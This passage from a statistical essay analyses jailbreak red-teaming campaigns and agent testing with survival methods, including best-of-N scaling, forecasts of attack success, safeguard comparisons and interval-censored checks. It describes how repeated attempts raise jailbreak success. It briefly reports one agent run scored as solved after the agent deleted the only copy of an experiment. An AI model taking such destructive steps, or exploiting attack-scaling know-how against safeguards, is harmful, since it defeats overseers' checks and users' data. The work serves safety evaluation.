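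Nobody asks for that level of safety from a chatbot, but more modest targets are also impractical to demonstrate. Suppose outsiders will spend 100,000 hours a year attacking a model, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of a success within the year is below 1%. The 3F/ε rule gives 30 million failure-free hours, or 15,000 people working full time for a year. Reliability engineers can draw their test inputs from records of normal operation, but such records are a poor guide to what attackers will try, because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

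Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, in which several separately written programs do the same job. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. If they fail on the same inputs, the second program adds no reliability. Showing that the failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as the redundancy was supposed to save.

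Layered safeguards for language models raise the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely classifiers agreed in ranking about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. A probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity, agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. This lower agreement is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

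### Comparing systems that rarely break

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's defence. The last-generation version screens prompts and answers separately. The exchange-classifier version reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage version adds a first screen that uses little compute, and in the production version that screen is a probe. The event was a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and assume a constant rate per query.

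| System | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The counts are too small to establish the paper's conclusion that the production version is the most robust of the four. If the production version were only as robust as the last-generation version, its campaign would still have a 15% chance of one find or none, given 14 finds in the two campaigns together. If it were only as robust as the two-stage version, the corresponding chance would be 52%.

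There is better evidence that the newer versions as a group improved on the old one. Together they had eight finds in 993,000 queries, and if all the versions were equally robust, the chance of so few would be about 4.5%. But the campaigns also differed in other ways. For the last two, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer of them, which may have led people to report fewer such attacks.

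The production campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is 0.0017 per hour. This bound is weaker than the 2025 prototype's because the campaign was shorter. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the campaign's single high-risk find took 30 hours, the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. A minimum tends to fall as the number of finds grows, so this measure favours a system with one find over a system with 13. The researchers recognise that such measures depend on the amount of testing, and they use the rate per query as their main result.

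Later in 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured attackers' costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken. For the latter two, the cost of a jailbreak is censored at the amount the testers spent on each model. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of a later model, Fable 5.1. A statement like this gives a bound only if the amount of testing is also known.

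The result also depends on what counts as critical. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. When a campaign has at most one success, one disputed case can decide whether the count is zero.

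### The 40-fold rise in expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The comparison is based on one test of each model, in which the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the earlier model and just over seven hours for the later one.

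If each time is a single draw from an exponential distribution, with mean θ_A for the earlier model and θ_B for the later one, then dividing each time by its mean gives two draws, U and V, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that V is more than r times U is the average of exp(−rU), which is 1/(1 + r). This equals 2.5% when r = 39. By symmetry, U is more than 39 times V with the same probability, so V/U lies between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases.

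The observed ratio of 40 equals V/U multiplied by the true ratio, θ_B/θ_A. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 40/39 to 40 × 39, or about 1 to 1,560, so the later model could be barely harder to break or more than a thousand times harder.

The interval also depends on the exponential assumption, which two observations are too few to test. Under a Weibull model with shape parameter k, the factor of 39 becomes 39^(1/k). If k = 2, so that success becomes more likely as work goes on, the interval narrows to between 6 and 250. If k = 0.5, it runs from 0.03 to about 61,000.

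The institute presents this pair of models as an example of progress, so how it chose them also matters. If testers attacked ten equally robust models once each, and the times were exponentially distributed, there would be a 49% chance that the longest time was at least 40 times the shortest. The institute has studied more than 30 systems, so if it picked this pair for its contrast, the interval above overstates the evidence for a real difference.

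The experts broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but they needed a new attack for the later one. The need for a new attack suggests a real improvement and is more persuasive than the ratio. However, the ten minutes leave out the time someone else spent discovering the public attack. In a 2025 talk, the institute's Xander Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further examples). One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. If each of those times also came from a single test, the intervals for the ratios would be 0.8 to 1,170 for the 30-fold difference and 0.3 to 390 for the tenfold one.

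With the same 40-fold ratio between the average times, five independent tests of each model would greatly narrow the exponential interval, to between 11 and 149. The tests would need different experts who had not seen each other's attacks, because anyone who already knows a working attack could repeat it in minutes.

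## Why the hazard falls when requests differ in difficulty

In most campaigns, the pooled hazard, which is calculated from all requests together, falls from one attempt to the next. This can happen even when each request has a constant hazard, provided that the constant differs between requests. A falling pooled hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that the model becomes more resistant or that the attacker runs out of ideas.

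Suppose half the requests break with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. At attempt 1 the pooled hazard is the average, 0.255. The easy requests soon break and leave the risk set, so the hard ones make up a growing share of it and the pooled hazard falls toward 0.01.

| Attempt | Easy requests' share of the risk set | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% |
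| 2 | 34% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

No request became harder to break. The same thing happens with any mixture of constant hazards. Let h(t) be the average of p among the requests still unbroken before attempt t, and V(t) the variance of p among them. A request gets through the attempt with probability 1 − p, so the average of p among those that get through is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p:

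h(t + 1) = (h(t) − h(t)² − V(t)) / (1 − h(t)) = h(t) − V(t)/(1 − h(t))

A variance can't be negative, so if each request's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay the same. If the pooled hazard rises by more than chance would explain, at least some requests must have become easier to break during the campaign, whereas a fall is compatible with constant hazards.

Statisticians call an unobserved difference of this kind frailty, a term that the demographer James Vaupel and colleagues introduced in 1979 in work on human mortality. Frailty also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose a new defence halves every request's hazard, to 0.25 and 0.005. The pooled hazard also halves at attempt 1, but by attempt 5 it is 6.5% with the defence and 4.0% without, because the defended model has more easy requests left to break. The survival curves correctly show that the defence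 helps, since 61% of requests hold for five attempts with it and 49% without, but a hazard ratio averaged over the campaign would understate the benefit. The Cox model of Talokar and colleagues avoids this problem by giving each request its own baseline.

### Topol's falling hazard

In Topol's experiment, every attempt sent the same prompt in a fresh conversation, so Phi-3 Mini had no record of earlier attempts and its guardrails could not have weakened from one attempt to the next. Topol nevertheless interpreted the early peak in the model's hazard as "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken", and suggested closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window. Resetting the conversation can't help, because every attempt already started in a new one.

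Unless the software changed, each prompt's hazard is constant under this design, so only chance or differences between prompts could make the pooled hazard fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If all 60 prompts had the same hazard, the break rate should have been similar in both halves of the campaign, but 26 of 60 prompts broke in the first half and five of the remaining 34 in the second (p ≈ 0.005). The prompts differ partly by category, as 16 of the 20 misinformation prompts broke, compared with five of the 20 on illegal activities. Prompts also seem to differ within categories. Fifteen of the misinformation prompts broke in the first five attempts, but only one of the remaining five prompts broke in the next five attempts.

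Topol describes the hazards of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 as largely constant. The prompts could still have differed in difficulty, because when all the hazards are small, their variance is tiny and the pooled hazard barely falls. If half the prompts had a hazard of 0.5% and half 1.5%, the pooled hazard would fall by only 0.0025 percentage points after the first attempt.

The paper also suggests choosing between models by the shape of the hazard, with Phi-3 for brief interactions and Qwen3 for long-running applications. The experiment had no long interactions, so it doesn't show how either model behaves late in a conversation. Limiting identical requests would still be a sensible defence, because each repetition gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

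Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) also found evidence that requests differ in difficulty. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, they made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed, with all unbroken requests tied for last place. Rankings for different models typically had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, so requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others. Tying the unbroken requests is reasonable when all have the same attempt limit, though it hides any differences among them.

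When the attack adapts, a falling hazard is harder to interpret. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the attack method TAP succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first refinement step. The paper concludes that "the easy wins come first" and that further steps bring diminishing returns. But counts of successes would fall even with a constant hazard, because fewer requests are left at each step. If every request had a constant hazard of 50%, half of all eventual successes would come at step 1. Calculating the hazard also requires the number of requests at risk at each step. Even if the hazard did fall, the cause could be differences between requests, an attacker with fewer ideas left, or both. The same ambiguity arises with AI agents, whose tasks also differ in difficulty.

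The pooled hazard can fall because requests differ in difficulty or because the hazard falls within every request. A tester can separate these explanations by running the whole campaign several times on each request. If requests differ, the same ones will tend to break early each time. A single campaign that stops at the first success is not enough, because it gives only one event time per request, and a mixture of constant hazards can produce exactly the same pooled data as a hazard that falls within every request.

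### The beta-geometric model

To forecast what happens with more attempts, an analyst needs a distribution for p across requests. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If hazards vary across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the average hazard is a/(a + b). When a is small, many requests have hazards close to zero. If each request's hazard is constant, the event times follow a beta-geometric distribution.

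The pooled hazard takes one step to derive. A request gets through t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − p)^(t−1). Multiplying the density by this factor gives another beta distribution, with b + t − 1 in place of b. Its average is the pooled hazard at attempt t:

h(t) = a/(a + b + t − 1)

Multiplying the factors 1 − h(1), 1 − h(2) and so on gives the survival function:

S(t) = [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + t − 1)/(a + b + t − 1)]

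In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, this product is Γ(a + b)Γ(b + t) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + t)). For large t it is approximately

S(t) ≈ C × t^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in the budget divides the share of unbroken requests by the same number, 10^a. With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the pooled hazard falls from 10% at the first attempt to 3.6% at attempt 10 and 0.5% at attempt 100. About 55% of requests remain unbroken after ten attempts, 20% after 100 and 6.5% after 1,000. If every request had a hazard of 10% at every attempt, only about one in 38,000 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

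The power law comes from the hardest requests. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests have hazards below about 1/N, because the others have probably broken. If the density of the hazard p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of requests with hazards below 1/N is proportional to N^(−a). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, a power law at large budgets requires a density of this form near zero, and that such a density always produces one. They also checked this explanation against the data from Hughes and colleagues, where each request's chance of remaining unbroken fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while for most models the average over all requests followed a power law.

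### Requests that never break

The beta-geometric model assumes that every request breaks eventually. Some may never break, for example because a filter blocks every answer on that subject. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients whose disease never returns, and they use a cure model, which adds a fraction π of cases that never have the event:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

Here S₀(t) is the survival function of the requests that can break. As the budget grows, the attack success rate (ASR) levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

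No finite number of attempts can distinguish a hazard of zero from a very low one. A request that breaks once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 99% chance of holding for 100 attempts and a 37% chance of holding for 10,000. The estimate of π therefore depends heavily on the formula for S₀(t).

Two statistical models match Phi-3's survival at attempts 5 and 10. One is a cure model in which 46% of prompts never break and the rest have a hazard of 28%. The other is a beta-geometric model with a = 0.245 and b = 0.86, in which every prompt eventually breaks. The table gives the share of prompts broken under each.

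| Model | By attempt 5 | By attempt 10 | By attempt 100 | By attempt 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure model | 43% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Beta-geometric | 43% | 52% | 72% | 84% |

Within the first ten attempts, the beta-geometric and cure curves differ most at attempt 1, by seven percentage points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors with 60 prompts. A longer campaign would easily distinguish the two models. In 90 more attempts on each of the 29 unbroken prompts, the beta-geometric model predicts about 12 breaks and the cure model about one. Even if only one prompt broke, the rest could still have hazards of, say, one in 100,000 rather than zero.

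Judge errors make a cure fraction even harder to detect, because false alarms can eventually make even an unbreakable request appear to break.

### Forecasting with SABER

Hughes and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request partly because nobody had a reliable way to predict the result from fewer. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that broke within 10,000 attempts had done so by attempt 100, which leaves a large minority that a shorter campaign would have missed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta-geometric model to estimate how many. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

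1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes, without stopping at the first.
2. Find the values of a and b that make these counts most probable.
3. Extend the curve from n attempts to a larger number N.

In the version that worked best, the last step uses the power law only for the change between n and N. The constant C cancels, which leaves

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

For example, the attack ADV-LLM broke about 63% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini within 100 attempts, and the estimate of a was 0.16. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share of 37% by (1/10)^0.16, or 0.69, so the forecast share of requests broken is about 75%.

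Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a simpler method that estimates each request's hazard as its share of successful attempts. A request with no success in 100 attempts then has an estimated hazard of zero and is forecast never to break, so the method is in effect a cure model that counts every unbroken request as cured. Nearly all requests with at least one success are forecast to break within 1,000 attempts, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is almost exactly the share of requests broken within the first 100.

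The experiment used the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues, with three attacks, two models and two judges, making 12 combinations. To establish the true success rates, the researchers drew 10,000 responses per request in each combination. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The table shows four of the 12 combinations. "Text augmentation" makes random changes to a prompt's characters, as in Best-of-N. Jailbreak-R1 is a language model that writes attack prompts.

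| Attack and target | Judge | True ASR at 1,000 | Simple forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1 mini | Language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

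An average error in percentage points makes a forecast look more accurate than it is when most success rates are close to 100%. In the last row, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would remain unbroken, nearly three times the true figure of 1.3%. It also tends to err in the dangerous direction, underestimating the ASR in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimating it in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency.

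The success counts passed a test of fit to a beta distribution in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1 for the distribution to fit, which could mean that some requests are nearly unbreakable and others nearly undefended.

SABER can also estimate the budget needed to reach a given success rate. Raising the ASR from 80% to 95% means cutting the unbroken share from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, which takes 4^(1/a) times as many attempts. The multiplier is 4 when a = 1, 16 when a = 0.5 and about 5,800 when a = 0.16. Feng and colleagues write that the budget is surprisingly modest when a is small, but their formula implies the opposite. In the three cases they report, they forecast that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and it actually took 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts used 200 attempts per request, so none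 extrapolated very far.

A tester with a limited number of attempts also has to choose between testing more requests and making more attempts on each. With about 800 attempts, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points. Five attempts on each of 159 requests gave 3.4, and 20 attempts on each of 40 gave 3.5. A few attempts show roughly how difficult a request is, but it takes many requests to see how widely difficulty varies.

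SABER assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, so it doesn't apply to attackers who learn from each reply. The beta-geometric model can still be fitted to data from a campaign that stops at the first success, but those data contain less information about each request. A request that breaks at attempt 3 could easily have a hazard of 10% or 30%, and further attempts would help distinguish between them.

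### The trap model and the hardest prompt

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenged the power law itself. The paper adapts a model from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. Each prompt has a fixed barrier A, and each random variation of the prompt adds a further barrier H. The chance that one response is a jailbreak is

exp(−A − H/θ), or 1 if that is smaller

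where θ is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's responses are. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across prompts.

If every attempt uses a new variation and draws one response, only the prompt's average success rate p matters. Biroli defines the effective barrier as E = −log p and shows that it approximately follows a normal distribution across prompts. The survival function after N attempts is then the average of exp(−N × exp(−E)) over that distribution.

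This model and SABER's differ on the hardest prompts. After N attempts, the unbroken prompts are mostly those with E above log N. With SABER's beta distribution for p, the share of prompts above log N falls by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. With this model's normal distribution for E, that factor increases with each tenfold step, so the exponent of the power law rises slowly with the budget.

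Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. SABER uses a constant exponent, so a rising one would explain why it usually underestimates success rates.

For two Qwen models and 400 prompts, Biroli fitted three curves to results from up to 100 variations per prompt and used them to forecast a separate run with 10,000. The table shows the factor by which each curve typically misjudged the share of prompts still unbroken, converted from the published errors. A factor of 1 would mean a perfect forecast.

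| Target | Judge | Trap model | SABER's beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The trap model was the most accurate in every row. However, fitting it took 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per prompt, and the run it forecast had only 10,000. The results are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but they don't show that a tester could get the same accuracy from a small campaign. The trap model also assumes independent variations, so, like SABER, it doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

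Biroli kept prompts that never succeeded, treating them as censored observations. An alternative fit left out prompts with too few successes to analyse individually and some that gave implausible estimates. For Llama 3.1 8B, this fit excluded 20 of the 100 prompts and raised the estimated typical success rate per attempt from about 6% to 13%, making the model look about twice as easy to break.

Any smooth curve eventually fails on a finite set of prompts. With P prompts, the expected share still unbroken after N attempts is

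S(N) = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N] / P

Each term falls exponentially, and the term for the hardest prompt falls most slowly. Once N is well above 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest hazard in the set, the other terms are negligible and S(N) is close to (1 − p_min)^N / P. S(N) then falls exponentially rather than as a power law, and the pooled hazard levels off at p_min, which is 1% in the mixture at the start of this section.

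On Qwen2.5 3B, with Granite as the judge, the change came after about 110 attempts. It came earlier when Biroli drew smaller random subsets of the prompts, as expected if the size of the set causes it. Other researchers had interpreted a similar change as a new law of jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a related explanation for Llama 3 8B, whose success rate in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the data had no tail of extremely hard requests. An exponential fall at the end of a curve therefore mostly describes one or a few prompts and is a poor basis for forecasts about new ones.

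Judge errors matter most on the hardest prompts. Biroli checked 500 responses from Qwen2.5 3B by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest prompts, two of the 97 responses that only Granite flagged were harmful. The change at 110 attempts therefore reflects Granite's false alarms more than real jailbreaks. With the HarmBench classifier, the trap model's estimate for the change is about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

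The choice of judge also determines whether there seems to be a cure fraction. After 10,000 attempts on the same model, all 400 prompts had broken when Granite was the only judge, but 39 had not when both judges had to agree. Those 39 may be unbreakable by this attack or may have hazards below about one in 10,000. A tester should have a person read the response from a late success on a hard prompt before treating it as evidence that every prompt can be broken.

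## Failures known only to lie between two checks

The estimates so far use the exact attempt or step at which each event happened. Testers can record this in a jailbreak campaign if a judge reads every response, but they can't in many agent tests. They may grade outputs in batches of 50, inspect an agent's files once an hour, or grade a long run only when it ends, as *Agents' Last Exam* does. The failure is then interval-censored, meaning that it happened after the last clean check, at time L, and no later than the first failed check, at time R.

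Each run contributes the probability of an event between its two checks, so the likelihood is the product over all runs of

S(L_i) − S(R_i)

A run that fails before its first check contributes a factor of 1 − S(R) to the likelihood, and a run in which no check finds a failure contributes S(L). If there is a check after every attempt, the formula gives the same likelihood as exact failure times would.

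The formula assumes that the check times are unrelated to the failure. An engineer who looks in because the agent has started behaving oddly violates this assumption. The formula also assumes that a failure stays visible until the next check, which is often untrue of agents. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent went on to solve the task. In one run scored as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. A grade at the end would miss this deletion, however the analyst treated the interval.

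### Recording the failure at the check or at the midpoint

Analysts often avoid intervals by choosing a single time for each failure, either the check that found it or the midpoint between the two checks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of λ = 0.1 per hour, so the average wait is ten hours, and a tester checks every Δ hours until the agent fails. The chance of failure in any one gap is 1 − exp(−λΔ), so the average time of the detecting check is

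Δ/(1 − exp(−λΔ))

The average midpoint is Δ/2 earlier. The last column of the table shows how much precision interval records retain when the analyst uses the interval likelihood. A value of 92% means 100 runs with interval records give as much precision as 92 runs with exact failure times.

| Gap between checks | Average wait, recorded at detecting check | Average wait, recorded at midpoint | Precision kept by the interval likelihood |
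|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5 hours | 10.0 hours | 99.9% |
| 5 hours | 12.7 hours | 10.2 hours | 98% |
| 10 hours | 15.8 hours | 10.8 hours | 92% |
| 20 hours | 23.1 hours | 13.1 hours | 72% |

Recording a failure at the check that detects it makes the failure time too late by about half a gap on average. Recording it at the midpoint of the gap reduces this error, but the time is still too late on average because, with a constant hazard λ, more failures fall in the first half of a gap than in the second. For short gaps of length Δ, the remaining error is about λΔ²/12, so doubling the gap roughly quadruples it. The interval likelihood has neither bias in large samples. For example, if checks are ten hours apart and 63.2% of the runs still going fail in each gap, the estimated hazard is −log(1 − 0.632)/10, or 0.1 per hour.

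Different checking schedules can make identical systems appear to differ. If one tester checks this agent hourly and another every ten hours, the second will record an average time to failure about 50% longer. Kapetanakis, Prawitz and Schlichting (2019), in *Assessment-schedule matching in unanchored indirect treatment comparisons of progression-free survival*, warn of the same bias when researchers compare cancer trials that scan patients at different intervals.

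Simulations support using the midpoint for simple summaries. In *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval-Censored Data*, Iijima, Momozaki and Ando (2026) estimated the area under part of a survival curve from simulated datasets of 100 patients. Recording each failure at the check that detected it overstated the area by 11.1% with three follow-up checks, 9.5% with five, 6.0% with ten and 3.3% with 20. The midpoint and Turnbull's estimator, described below, were within 1% in every case. The researchers recommend the midpoint because it works with ordinary software. The gap between their checks was at most a quarter of the average wait, unless a patient missed one, and the table above also shows little midpoint bias at such gaps.

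The midpoint is riskier in a regression. In a simulation in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, midpoint-based 95% intervals for two of the three coefficients never contained the true value in 200 repetitions. With the interval likelihood, coverage for those two was about 97% and 81%. The choice of failure time can also change the conclusion from real data. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* examined recent use of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and cognitive impairment in patients whose visits were about 92 days apart. The hazard ratio was 1.47 (95% interval 1.09 to 2.00) when impairment was dated to the midpoint between visits, but 1.21 (0.87 to 1.68) when it was dated to the visit that detected it. An explanatory variable that changes during an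 agent's run, such as the amount of text in its context, could cause the same problem, because the chosen failure time determines which value goes into the regression.

### Turnbull's estimator

Bruce Turnbull's estimator extends Kaplan-Meier from exact times to intervals, and it gives the Kaplan-Meier curve when all the censoring is on the right. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, first shows that the best-fitting curve can fall only within certain short intervals. When all the Ls and Rs are sorted together, these are the stretches that run from an L to an R with no other L or R between them.

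Take five invented agent runs with irregular checks, in hours.

| Run | Last clean check (L) | First failed check (R) | Short intervals that fit the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (start) | 3 | 1–3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1–3 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 1–3 or 5–6 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 5–6 |
| E | 8 | none | after 8 |

The short intervals are hours 1–3, hours 5–6 and everything after hour 8. A failure at hour 3.5 would fit the records of B and C, but one between hours 1 and 3 would fit A's as well, so moving probability from 3.5 to the earlier interval always raises the likelihood.

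The rest is a loop:

1. Give each short interval an equal share of the probability, here 1/3.
2. Divide each run among the short intervals that fit its record, in proportion to their current shares. C counts half toward 1–3 and half toward 5–6, and the other runs each count wholly toward one interval.
3. Add up the runs in each interval and divide by the number of runs. The new shares are 2.5/5, 1.5/5 and 1/5, or 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.
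4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

On the second pass, C counts 0.625 toward 1–3, because 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30) = 0.625. The shares become 0.525, 0.275 and 0.20, and they settle at 0.533, 0.267 and 0.20. Turnbull proved that the likelihood rises at each pass until it reaches its maximum, though it can rise slowly in exceptional cases.

Estimated survival is 1 up to hour 1, 0.467 from hour 3 to hour 5, and 0.2 from hour 6 to hour 8. It must fall from 1 to 0.467 between hours 1 and 3, but no check distinguishes one path of decline from another, so all of them give the same likelihood and S(2) could be anything from 0.467 to 1. The curve is also undetermined after hour 8. The flat stretch from hour 3 to hour 5 comes from the method and is not evidence that agents are safe during those hours.

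Researchers who need a value inside a gap have to add an assumption. One option in *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes* is a straight line between the ends of the interval, which here gives S(2) = 0.73. A parametric model instead puts its own formula for S into the interval likelihood. For the exponential model, the five factors multiply to

exp(−15λ) × (1 − exp(−3λ))³ × (1 − exp(−5λ))

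This is largest at λ = 0.189 per hour, which gives S(2) = 0.69. A Weibull or log-logistic curve would give a different S(2). The data can show that a formula fits badly at the checks, but not which formula is right between them.

### One check per run

When a tester checks each run only once, the results are current-status data. A run checked at time c contributes S(c) if it had not failed and 1 − S(c) if it had. Suppose an agent attempts tasks of five lengths, ten runs at each, and a tester grades each run at the end. Let T be the task length at which a run would fail, so that a success means T is greater than the length tested. (Measured success rates at different task lengths are data of this kind.)

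| Task length | Successes out of 10 | Raw success rate | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raw rates rise from 0.70 to 0.80, so they can't be a survival function. Isotonic regression finds the closest sequence that moves in only one direction. According to *Causal isotonic regression* (2018), one attraction is that the analyst doesn't have to choose a smoothing setting. The usual method, pooling adjacent violators, goes through the rates in order and replaces any two neighbours that are in the wrong order with their combined rate, which here is (7 + 8)/20 = 0.75.

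The likelihood leads to the same answer. With s₂ and s₃ for survival at 30 minutes and one hour, the relevant part is

s₂⁷(1 − s₂)³ × s₃⁸(1 − s₃)²

The expression peaks at s₂ = 0.7 and s₃ = 0.8, but these values break the rule s₂ ≥ s₃. The best permitted values are equal, so the expression becomes s¹⁵(1 − s)⁵, which is largest at s = 0.75. This combined rate is below the 0.90 before it and above the 0.40 after it, so the calculation stops. If the 15-minute tasks had produced only seven successes, their rate of 0.70 would have been below 0.75, and all three lengths would have had to share the rate 22/30, or 0.73.

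Estimated survival is 0.75 at one hour and 0.40 at two, so the median time to failure is between one and two hours. A more exact figure requires assuming a shape for the survival curve between those checks.

Grading errors shift these estimates, and McKeown and Jewell (2010), in *Misclassification of current status data*, adapted the pooling method to allow for them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failed runs and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If S is true survival, the share of runs that pass is 0.95S + 0.10(1 − S), so S equals the pass rate minus 0.10, divided by 0.85. This correction raises the pooled value only from 0.75 to 0.76, but it lowers survival at four hours from 0.20 to 0.12, because about 44% of the passes there would be failures the judge missed.

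### Why one check per run teaches slowly

The error of a Kaplan-Meier estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. When each run is checked once, at times spread over a continuous range, the error of the isotonic estimate shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

Suppose the aim is to estimate S(5), the probability that a run lasts beyond hour 5. If a run is observed continuously and fails at hour 2, we know it did not last to hour 5. If a run is checked only once, at hour 9, and has failed by then, it may have failed before or after hour 5, so the useful runs are mainly those checked near hour 5. Among n runs, the number checked within a window of width w around hour 5 is proportional to nw, which gives a chance error of about 1/√(nw). Widening the window reduces that error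 but adds a bias proportional to w, because survival changes across the window. The two balance when w is about 1/√(nw), so both w and the error are proportional to n^(−1/3).

More checks per run don't always restore the usual √n convergence rate. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) cites rates of n^(1/3) or (n log n)^(1/3) for Turnbull's estimator, and √n only under a further assumption. Margins of error are also harder to calculate. *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (2017) notes that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the cases, doesn't reproduce the estimator's error distribution even in large samples. Assuming the curve is smooth lets the estimate converge faster, as *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) shows.

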